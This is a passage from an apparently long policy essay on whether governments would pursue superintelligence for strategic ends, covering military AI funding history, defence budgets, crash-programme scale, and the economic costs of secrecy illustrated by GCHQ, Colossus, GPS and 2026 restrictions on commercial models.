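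Ding and Dafoe test their prediction by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian armed forces worked hard to electrify. They trained scientists, sponsored research and were the country's largest buyers of electrical equipment. Their successes included advanced electric mines and, in 1904, the first use of radio jamming in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. German forces could intercept detailed Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men.

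To check whether Russia was simply bad at adopting new technology of any kind, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which had few civilian uses at the time. Russia had 18 modern ones before the war, and some were as good as any in the world. A weak civilian economy thus seems to have mattered less for a specialised weapon than for a general technology. The evidence is limited, because the comparison involves only two countries and Russian submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines. Still, it suggests that a state can sometimes excel at a narrow weapon without a strong civilian industry in the same field, as the Soviet Union later did with missiles.

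Fiske complained in the 1890s that most of the US Navy's best electricians had left for civilian jobs. He also wrote that American investment in electrical research and companies was many times greater than the cost of all the Navy's ships. If AI follows the same pattern, a government that built general AI only for its armed forces would struggle to keep up with a rival that also let companies use and improve it. The government would then have a strategic reason to share the system with companies, even if it did not care about prosperity.

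Superintelligence might not follow this pattern. Ding and Dafoe thought in 2021 that if AI took as long as electricity, its main military effects might not arrive until about the 2050s. Much of the delay with electricity came from people having to invent complementary equipment and learn to use it, and a superintelligence could do much of that work itself. The government would then need fewer ideas from civilian engineers, but it would still need chips, power stations and factories, which in the United States mostly belong to private companies.

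## Do military AI programmes drive general AI, or draw on it?

Military programmes drove AI research for its first three decades, but today they mostly draw on it. Companies now pay for the largest models and employ most of the people who build them, and armed forces buy the results. A state crash programme could make the military a driver again, although it would probably start with commercial chips, researchers and models.

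### When the military paid for AI

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to tell patterns apart, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. ARPA, the agency behind the ARPANET, became the main sponsor of AI research in 1963, when it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for computing research, part of which supported an AI group. It later funded similar groups at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

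ARPA's managers in the 1960s tended to choose talented people and let them pick their own problems. One result was Shakey, a robot that could plan a route around boxes in a laboratory. The Army got no useful machine out of it, but in 1968 researchers on the project published A*, a method for finding the shortest path between two points. Video games and navigation software still use it.

This freedom ended in 1969, when Congress told the Pentagon to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, and ARPA began to ask for results that soldiers could use.

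### Strategic Computing

The agency, by then called DARPA, made its most ambitious attempt at AI between 1983 and 1993. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the cost at about $1 billion, or between $2 billion and $3 billion in today's money. Japan had just started a government programme to build intelligent computers, and the fear of falling behind helped DARPA get the money from Congress.

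DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles. All three depended on the same general technologies, such as computer vision, speech recognition, faster chips, and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The planners expected work on the military applications to advance these technologies. In effect, they assumed that a strategic project would have to produce general abilities.

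The programme did not produce the general abilities on schedule. In 1985, the Army's vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at 3 kilometres an hour. Expert systems were hard to extend beyond the cases their designers had foreseen. In 1987, Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, dismissed expert systems as clever programming and cut the AI budget deeply. DARPA shifted the remaining money towards fast parallel computers, which do many calculations at once, and the programme ended without producing machine intelligence.

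It did leave a civilian legacy. Carnegie Mellon used some of the money to build self-driving vans, one of which learned to steer with a small neural network in 1989. In 1995, a later van steered itself for 98% of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. DARPA's planning research also led to DART, a program that scheduled troop and supply movements before the Gulf War. DARPA officials said its savings repaid 30 years of spending on AI. That claim came from the agency that had spent the money, and the savings were the military's, so it doesn't establish a benefit to the civilian economy.

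### How companies took over

The military contributed less to the methods behind today's models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, moved from the United States to Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on military money. In 2012, Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that most current language models use.

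A DARPA project to build an assistant for military staff led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, and the agency's desert and city races for driverless vehicles trained many of the engineers who later built self-driving cars. But these projects cost little compared with what companies were spending. By 2024, companies were producing nearly 90% of notable new AI models, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

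The US Army now also relies on technology companies for expertise. In June 2025, it made four technology executives, including people from OpenAI and Meta, part-time lieutenant colonels so that they could advise it. In the 1960s, by contrast, researchers often needed a military sponsor to get a powerful computer.

### The money today

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has said that AI makes up about 1% of the US defence budget. The 2027 budget request would make that share much larger. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists $58.5 billion for AI and for a project to connect the armed services' command networks. That is 4% of the whole request, which is about $1.45 trillion according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B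 in Defense Funding*. Including another $53.6 billion for drones would bring the share to nearly 8%, but much of the drone money would buy aircraft, spare parts and training.

Of the $58.5 billion, $46 billion is for government-owned AI infrastructure. The administration wants Congress to approve that part through budget reconciliation, a separate procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The remaining $12.5 billion is about 1.1% of the $1.1 trillion regular defence budget, and some of it pays for networks rather than AI. Scharre's figure is therefore about right for the regular budget but too low for the administration's full request.

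Congress may never approve the larger figure. It had not advanced the reconciliation package when UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense* described the Senate's alternative, and temporary government funding expires on 11 December 2026. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, says Congress is "out of time" to use reconciliation, according to Defense Daily. The Senate bill would move nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular budget, but most of that appears to be for munitions and missile defence. The bill includes $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, compared with the roughly $55 billion the administration had requested, Fox News reported.

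Companies spend far more than the military does. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. At that rate, they would spend the full cost of the Strategic Computing programme, in today's prices, in less than two days. The Pentagon's $46 billion, meant to last several years, is about 7% of what the four companies planned to spend that year.

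This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the companies' totals include Amazon's warehouses and many computers unrelated to frontier AI, while some military and intelligence spending is secret. But secret AI spending would have to be more than ten times the public request to close the gap, and that much spending would take up about half of the defence budget.

### Buying commercial models

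Most current military use of language models is spin-on, the military use of technology first developed for civilian markets. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In December 2025, it gave its staff access to a version of Google's Gemini. The contracts are worth at most $800 million in total, about an eighth of one per cent of the four large companies' planned spending for 2026, so they can have paid for very little of the models' development.

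DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon is fitting commercial models into battle management, threat detection and supply logistics. It also found a $29.5 billion Pentagon spending plan for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and supercomputers. Procurement documents include a separate $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which received nothing in the previous two years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

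These plans concern who owns the computers. They don't require the Pentagon to train its own frontier model, and a military data centre that runs a commercial model on commercial chips would still be spin-on.

The government has a reason to build its own model, because suppliers can refuse to let it use theirs for some purposes. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Switching to another supplier would be cheaper than building a model and would give the government most of the same freedom, as long as at least one supplier accepted its terms.

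### Washington's plans for a national effort

The best-known call for a larger programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2024. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" with the stated strategic aim of "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence.

The commission's proposal was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. It recommended long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and priority for their supplies under defence production rules. The government would mostly have bought the technology from companies rather than building it in its own laboratory. Congress has not created the programme.

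In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed several projects in *Memos to the President*. One was a large AI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge, to give the government ready access to AI "designed for national advantage". The memos also call artificial general intelligence the next general-purpose technology and compare it with electrification. The think tank wanted the cluster for national security and assumed that the underlying technology would reshape the economy anyway.

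The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, does build models. According to ExecutiveGov, the Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use it to produce scientific foundation models, large models that researchers can adapt to many problems. The platform would also support robotic laboratories. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons as well as batteries and medicines, so the same models could serve military and civilian work.

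The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gives both strategic and economic reasons for developing AI. It describes a race for "global technology dominance" and an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but also calls AI an important frontier of economic growth. The Manhattan Project had no comparable economic purpose.

How far Genesis could drive general AI depends on its access to commercial computing. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay for the Alexander Hamilton Society, Benson Pham argues that a platform based in government laboratories has no mechanism for using what companies know about building ever larger systems. This is only partly true, because the department signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia. The agreements still support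 Pham's broader point, since the government turned to companies for models and chips as soon as it had a mission.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". The force does not build or buy AI systems. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so its report is due around 12 February 2027.

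Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The force's report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

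At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force asked the president's science advisers to study AI's risks. It discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael will set up a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents.

Trump's AI task force has both strategic and economic aims. Kupor said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that "we need to win" and that innovation must not be held up. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), Trump has made clear that he puts outpacing China and preserving the economic gains from AI above public worries about it. So far, none of this has produced a government that wants superintelligence only for strategic competition.

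### China's approach

China's formal policy of civil-military fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. Pham describes it as coercion of private companies under party direction. These companies are often the source of the technology. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers they identified were private technology companies founded after 2010, not the large state-owned arms manufacturers.

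The Chinese government also supports research into general AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project points to two Beijing institutes that openly pursue it and notes that the United States had no national programme with that name. But an institute's ambitions are weak evidence of its resources. In 2023, private investment in AI was almost nine times as high in the United States as in China, which ranked second.

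China's official AI policy focuses heavily on adoption. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and software agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Factories, hospitals and public services are among the intended users. This is closer to Ding and Dafoe's account of electricity, in which armies gained most from a strong civilian industry, than to a secret race to build one decisive machine.

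The Chinese government has also set up a fund of a trillion yuan, or $138 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies. Pham cites it as evidence that the American advantage is eroding. Spread evenly over its planned 20 years, the fund would provide about $7 billion a year, roughly 1% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The fund would not pay for a frontier programme by itself, but Chinese companies can also rely on cheaper electricity and other state support.

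### How large could a crash programme be?

Epoch AI estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) that the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 if it spent the same share of gross domestic product on a national AI project as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak. That share was about 0.8%, or $240 billion a year today. The training run would use 10,000 times as many operations as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

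The estimate assumes the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training usually achieves perhaps 40% of that. Together they would do about 1.1 × 10²² useful operations a second, so the run would take seven months. It would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average.

Commercial training runs have grown much larger since then. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, or 25 times as many as GPT-4. Companies rarely publish such figures for newer models, but the largest runs had been growing about fivefold each year. If that growth continued, the largest commercial run at the end of 2027 would use about 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations. The state project would be seven times as large, a lead of about 15 months at that growth rate.

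A 15-month lead could matter in a close race. But a government that started now could hardly finish the project by the end of 2027, and the companies' training runs would grow another fivefold with each year of delay.

Money has also become a weaker reason for a state project. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is 2.7 times what the Apollo share would provide. The government could still pool the companies' chips, which none of them can do. The companies divide their chips among competing projects and use many of them to serve customers, whereas a government with emergency powers could use most of them for one training run.

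A government could also speed up construction. Pham reports that data centres in some areas wait up to seven years for a connection to the electricity grid. A government could build on military land, override local objections and give the project first claim on transformers and turbines. If power is the bottleneck, this help would be worth more than another $100 billion. But a government could also give the same help to private companies and leave them to build the models.

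### Who would pay for the frontier?

Civilian income currently supports nearly all frontier computing. The large cloud companies pay for data centres mainly from profits on advertising, retail and cloud services, and increasingly with borrowed money. OpenAI, which still loses money, projects spending $115 billion by 2029 and depends on investors who expect large sales later. A state that used the same chips and methods would benefit from this spending without repeating it.

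The advantage is greatest for chips, because designing a chip and preparing to manufacture it costs about the same however many the factory makes. Suppose this development costs $10 billion and each chip then costs $5,000 to produce. If customers buy ten million chips, development adds $1,000 to each, for a total of $6,000. If a government is the only customer and buys half a million, development adds $20,000 to each, for a total of $25,000, more than four times as much.

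The US government could bear the cost of a military chip supply chain in the early 1960s, when it bought every integrated circuit that American firms made. Military customers now account for only one or two per cent of the world's chip sales. A wholly separate military supply chain would have to duplicate an industry that civilian customers fund almost entirely.

A state could still finance a project entirely by itself. The Senate's proposed defence budget is 3.22% of American gross domestic product, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Matching the four companies' $650 billion would take about another 2% of GDP. That would be very unpopular in peacetime, but the United States spent more than a third of its output on defence at the height of the Second World War.

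The government might not need to match them, because it would have no customers to serve. The Special Competitive Studies Project argues that general AI is "not a pure hardware game" and that the country could afford several projects at once. It wrote this soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model at low cost. But DeepSeek was a private company that trained it on commercial Nvidia chips, so its success shows that a project can be cheap when it builds on a commercial base.

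Pham's preferred arrangement would keep that base. Its model is SEMATECH, a group of 14 American chip companies that worked together from 1987 to catch up with Japan. The companies and the Pentagon each paid half of its $200 million annual budget, but the companies chose the research. SEMATECH could not sell chips itself, and its board gave up federal money after 1996. Pham credits it with restoring American leadership, although a trade agreement with Japan and the growth of the personal computer market probably helped too.

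A similar group for AI would pay for shared research and help companies get power and permits, while the companies kept building and selling the models. The government would act for strategic reasons, but most of the direct benefits would go to commercial AI. A government with strategic aims has a good financial reason to build something economically valuable, because sales can cover costs that taxpayers would otherwise pay.

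The argument would fail if the expected sales did not come, investors lost confidence and companies stopped building larger models. A government that still believed in superintelligence would then have to fund frontier models itself, and military demand would drive general AI much as it did in the 1960s.

### Is a state project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner predicts in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington will decide they need a Manhattan Project for AI. The leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the national security agencies would take charge. As of December 2026, the researchers still work for companies, and the administration prefers voluntary agreements with those companies.

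The economist Maxwell Tabarrok accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises but rejects this conclusion. In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), he points out that electricity was also powerful, spread quickly and became essential to every army, yet no government gathered all the electrical engineers at a secret site. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories. Governments bought these technologies but often weren't the largest customers.

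Armed forces could draw on general AI and still keep their weapons secret, because a weapon's secrets can lie in the last steps of its production. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, which many countries have, but nobody can build one without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. Tabarrok expects AI to be a similarly widespread input, "intelligence on tap" that companies supply to everyone. The armed forces would add secret data, tools and plans, which they already know how to protect.

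This argument relied partly on the limits of 2024's models. GPT-4 alone could solve about 2% of the problems on a software engineering test, but a start-up's agent software, which let a model plan and use tools, raised the figure to between 14% and 23%. If so much of a system's usefulness came from the software around the model, the government could leave the model to private companies.

One reply is that a few engineers can write the surrounding software in a few months, so keeping it secret would not delay a rival for long. The hard parts are the chips, the enormous computing cluster and the methods that make training efficient. On this view, AI resembles nuclear weapons more than electricity, because it has a bottleneck comparable to uranium enrichment. A rival could bypass that bottleneck by stealing the finished model, so the government has a strong reason to guard the companies that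 train it.

Newer models have strengthened this reply. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest cyber range, is closer to a finished weapon than the models Tabarrok had in mind. It would still need secret intelligence to attack a real military network, so the last steps are still needed.

A government can also take control without anything like a Manhattan Project. It could offer a company protection from foreign spies in return for a say in its decisions, or threaten it. The company would keep its staff, customers and commercial models. This seems more likely than moving the work to a secret site, and the models would keep most of their economic value unless the government also restricted their sale.

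Whether governments take control of AI development also depends partly on timing. If AI automated many ordinary jobs several years before it could do AI research, governments would have time to notice and take control of the largest computing clusters. If AI gained both abilities at about the same time, the knowledge and chips might spread too widely before any government acted. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also denies that centralisation is inevitable.

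Tabarrok's critics and supporters both expect the state to rely on a system that can do a very wide range of tasks, but they disagree about who would control it. Even Aschenbrenner's secret project would therefore build a system with great potential economic value.

### How much general AI exists because of military demand?

AI would probably have developed more slowly before the 1990s without military money. Other sponsors included IBM and the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped pay for the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. But they spent less, and civilian support could be just as unreliable. Britain's civilian research council cut most of its support for AI after a critical review in 1973, and the field there took about a decade to recover. Nobody can say how many years ARPA's money saved, especially since the most useful later methods came largely from elsewhere.

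The effect of current military demand is easier to estimate. If the computing used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, losing a share m of it would delay progress by about

ln(1 / (1 − m)) / ln 5 years.

If military customers paid for 5% of this computing, losing them would delay progress by 12 days. If they paid for half, the delay would be about five months. Their real share is probably well below 5%, judging by the contracts the Pentagon has announced. Spending the whole $46 billion request in one year on the same kind of computing would bring progress forward by only about two weeks.

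The formula leaves out the effects of rivalry that don't involve military purchases. Fear of China helps companies win permits for power stations and argue against regulation, which may speed up their work. It also led the US government to restrict exports of advanced chips, which has cost Nvidia sales and pushed Chinese companies to develop alternatives. Nobody has measured the net effect, and it could easily be larger than the effect of military contracts.

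For now, forecasters of general AI can largely ignore military budgets. That would change if a government pooled the country's chips. In Epoch AI's scenario, doing so produces a lead of about 15 months, which is hundreds of times larger than any lead that current military purchases are likely to have produced.

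## Would the economy benefit if the government kept the system secret?

A secret system would add little to civilian output until the government released it or somebody else built a comparable one. Some value would reach the public anyway, through inventions, safer software and former staff. The economic loss would depend mainly on how long the secrecy lasted and whether companies were free to catch up.

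The earlier model of a pure strategist, who spends a share a of a budget B on general ability, needs one more factor to describe realised value. Let c be a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much of the system's general ability civilians can use. Realised value is then proportional to

c × a × B.

With an a of 0.1 and a hundred times the company's budget, the strategist built ten times as much general ability. If c is 0.05, the strategist's system does half as much for the economy as the company's freely sold one. If c is zero, it does nothing for the economy, however large the budget.

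### What would keep civilians from using it

Classification, which legally restricts information to people with official permission, would be the first barrier. Firms can't buy a system they don't know about, and the people who do know about it may not see what firms would use it for. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, wrote that most scientists try to be the first to publish because their work gains its value by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. A government that thought of superintelligence this way would classify it by default.

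Fear of theft would keep the system closed even if the public knew it existed. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so an American advance might strengthen China's armed forces before America's. They want a new data centre far from any city, with vetted staff and encrypted model parameters. Serving millions of customers from such a place would be difficult. A rival could also train its own model on answers sold over the internet, even without access to the parameters.

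This fear should fade as the rival catches up, which may not take long. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from an American think tank, cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. According to an essay titled *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, a country with a lead of a year or two could hack or bomb its rival's AI programme, share the technology, or just enjoy a year of growth at 10% or more. Growing by 10% instead of 2% for one year would add $2.4 trillion to the annual output of a $30 trillion economy. A government with no plan to attack would give up this extra output to protect a secret that would soon be worthless.

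A government might be willing to share the system but need all its computing power for strategic purposes. IAPS reports that in one set of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, giving models ten times as many tokens improved their performance by up to 59%. A state could therefore keep finding strategic uses for extra chips long after it had a working system. If it set aside only 5% of its chips for civilians, it might still realise more than 5% of the potential value, provided that it prioritised more valuable uses, such as cancer research, over less valuable ones, such as writing advertisements.

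The last barrier is the time firms need to adopt a technology, which was about 20 years for electric motors in American factories. Output can fall at first, because firms pay for new equipment and training before they see any gain. Even if a superintelligence shortened this period, firms can't reorganise around a system they have never tried, so most of the adoption time would be added to the years of secrecy.

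### Public-key cryptography

GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography shows what is lost through secrecy when other people can make the same discovery. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, strangers can communicate securely because the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

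Ellis proposed the idea in 1970. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, describes what followed. Clifford Cocks, also at GCHQ, worked out a practical method in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this work secret until December 1997. Meanwhile, the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinvented Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977.

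GCHQ kept its 1973 method of public-key encryption secret for 24 years, but this delayed civilian use by four years at most, because civilian researchers had found the method themselves by 1977. The NSA's tribute *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits the method with making secure banking and online commerce possible. The delay was probably shorter than four years, since few people in 1973 had a computer they could use for either.

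Secrecy also seems to have kept GCHQ from understanding the importance of its discovery. Schneier argues that its mathematicians missed this because soldiers receive keys through the chain of command and rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, didn't occur to them. The first military device known to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone, appeared in the 1980s, well after academics had published the method. A secret superintelligence project could miss civilian uses in the same way, although its staff could ask the system to suggest some.

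### Colossus

Britain hid its wartime codebreaking computer for longer. According to The Record, the engineer Tommy Flowers delivered Colossus to Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944. It helped codebreakers read messages between senior German commanders. After the war, the government kept two of the machines. According to a passage quoted in *Did Turing collaborate on the Colossus?*, in Communications of the ACM, it dismantled them in about 1960 and burnt the drawings.

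In 1975, the government released some photographs and a one-page description, then let the computer scientist Brian Randell interview the engineers, according to Times Higher Education. Randell presented the results in June 1976 at a conference in Los Alamos, which *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project* (Williams) describes as the first devoted to the history of computing. The audience included John Mauchly, who had helped build the ENIAC and had believed it was among the first machines of its kind, according to *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013). Many details of Colossus stayed secret until 2000.

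The first official release came 31 years after the machine started work, and the fuller one came after 56. The world economy lost much less time, because the US Army unveiled the ENIAC in 1946. Britain may have lost more, because its engineers had two years' more experience with large electronic machines than the public knew, and they couldn't mention it to investors or customers.

In both cases, the harm from secrecy ended when somebody else made the same invention. The same would be true of a secret superintelligence if companies kept working on their own systems. If the government had the lead it has in Epoch AI's scenario for a national project, the economy would lose roughly 15 months of benefits to secrecy. But if the state kept the chips it had pooled to get that lead, no American company could catch up, and civilians would have to wait for the government to relent or for a foreign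 developer to sell them something similar.

### GPS

The US military never hid GPS, but for years it gave civilians a worse version. In 1973 the Pentagon told its planners to consider civilian needs, and in 1981 it announced a policy of civilian access. Many histories say that Ronald Reagan opened the system to civilians in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, but Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, finds no directive from Reagan that changed the programme.

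The real restriction on GPS was "selective availability", a random error that the military added to the public signal so that enemies couldn't use the signal to aim weapons. Civilians found ways around it, and even the Department of Transportation began building a system to correct the error for aircraft.

After a year of argument between agencies, the Clinton administration decided in March 1996 to end the error within ten years. The White House's *1996 GPS Policy* (1996) also required the president to decide each year, starting in 2000, whether to keep it. Clinton ended it in May 2000, and his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) said that civilian receivers would become up to ten times more accurate. Civilians got the full benefit 22 years after the first satellite launch and five years after the system became fully operational. They had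 a less accurate service until then, so c was never zero.

The United States also had a strategic motive for opening GPS. Weeden describes a hope in Washington that if the whole world used GPS, other countries would see no need for their own satellites and would depend on a system that the US military controlled. Russia, China and the European Union built their own anyway. A government with a superintelligence might similarly sell access to its allies to keep them from building one. The economy would then benefit even though the government's reasons were purely strategic.

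### The restrictions of 2026

Until 2026, nobody had much evidence of how a government would treat a commercial AI model that it considered dangerous. The first restriction that year was voluntary. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, because the model was skilled at hacking, offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for using it to find and repair flaws in important software.

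Anthropic promised free use to the launch partners, mostly large technology firms, and to more than 40 other organisations. IAPS points out that the programme seemed to leave out makers of industrial control equipment such as Siemens, whose products run power grids and water plants. The public waited two months for a comparable model, Fable 5.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

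Officials feared that attackers could get past Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

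On 26 June, the government let a first group of American users regain access to Mythos 5. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

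At the government's request, OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the normal procedure because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives 9 July, 13 days later, as the date for the wider release.

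These episodes show that the US government will give up commercial value for security, at least for two or three weeks. The loss was small. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year, and its users could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost only the difference in value between Fable and the next best alternative. A Commerce Department spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) described the aim as keeping America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", which suggests that the government cares about more than security.

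The order may also be weak evidence of settled policy. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models. S&P Global (2026) reports testimony from a senior Commerce official that no other agencies had reviewed the order, because the law didn't require it.

A secret state project could stay closed for much longer, because it would face none of the pressure that Anthropic and its customers could apply. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove puts its value at about $1 trillion. One customer with staff in Canada sued the government, but a secret system would have no customers to sue over losing it.

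Washington has also become better able to restrict commercial models. Mayer Brown notes that the June order treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to official advice the software industry had relied on since 2009. In August, the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

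### The off-ramp

Unlike most advocates of a national project, Harris and Harris ask how the public would eventually benefit from it. They call for an economic "offramp", a way for abilities developed in the project's secure environment to enter the free market without endangering national security. They include it in a list of questions for the project's planners but don't design one. The closest they come to a mechanism is their idea of repaying investors from secure sales.

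The government could open the system in stages, as it did with GPS. It might start by publishing results, such as the design of a new drug. Later it could sell filtered access, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5. It might never release the parameters. Each stage would make the system more useful to civilians, but would also give rivals more to copy.

It is hard to decide when to move from one stage to the next. Harris and Harris want a long lead over China partly to gain time to learn how to control a superintelligence, so any release that shortened the lead would also make the project less safe. The project's leaders would probably also be cautious out of self-interest, because the public would blame them for a leak but not for failing to make a medicine that nobody knew they could make. The GPS policy dealt with this by setting a deadline, requiring a yearly decision from the president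 and giving the Department of Transportation an equal say with the Pentagon. An off-ramp without similar rules would depend on the goodwill of the few people who controlled the system.

### What would reach the public anyway

If the system stayed secret, the economy would probably benefit most from its inventions. A government could publish how to make a better battery without revealing how it discovered the method. It would be less willing to publish anything with a military use, such as a superconductor that helps to find submarines, and American law lets the government keep patent applications secret. Even so, a single major discovery could be worth more than years of ordinary access to the system.

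The government could also use the system to improve public services, for example by forecasting floods or catching tax fraud. Project Glasswing gives some idea of how far such benefits can spread. When a partner repairs a flaw in a web browser, everyone who installs the repair is safer, including people who have never heard of Mythos. But IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed security updates at least once a month. A strategist might not report the flaws at all, since an unrepaired flaw is a way into a rival's network.

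Staff would take knowledge with them when they left. The mathematician Max Newman, who helped design Colossus, moved to the University of Manchester after the war and reportedly had parts of the dismantled machines sent there. In 1948, engineers there ran the first program on a computer that stored its instructions electronically, and a local firm was selling a version by 1951. Newman couldn't discuss Colossus, but he knew that large electronic machines worked. It is unclear how much this sped up the Manchester project, because Newman had known the theory of such computers since the 1930s.

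Some of the equipment would still be useful after the project ended. A power station built for a secret data centre can supply homes for decades, although AI chips are out of date within a few years. But while the project lasted, it would compete with everyone else for turbines, transformers and chips, so civilian firms might be worse off.

### Growth before or after victory

How much the economy loses from secrecy also depends on what AI civilians already have when the decisive system arrives. In 2018, Paul Christiano predicted that AI would visibly transform the economy first, with world output doubling over some four-year period (growth of 19% a year) before it doubled in a single year. Christiano's main argument was that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually has nearly as much impact, so somebody builds and sells it first. The biggest exception Christiano acknowledged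 was nuclear weapons, because no earlier weapon was nearly as good.

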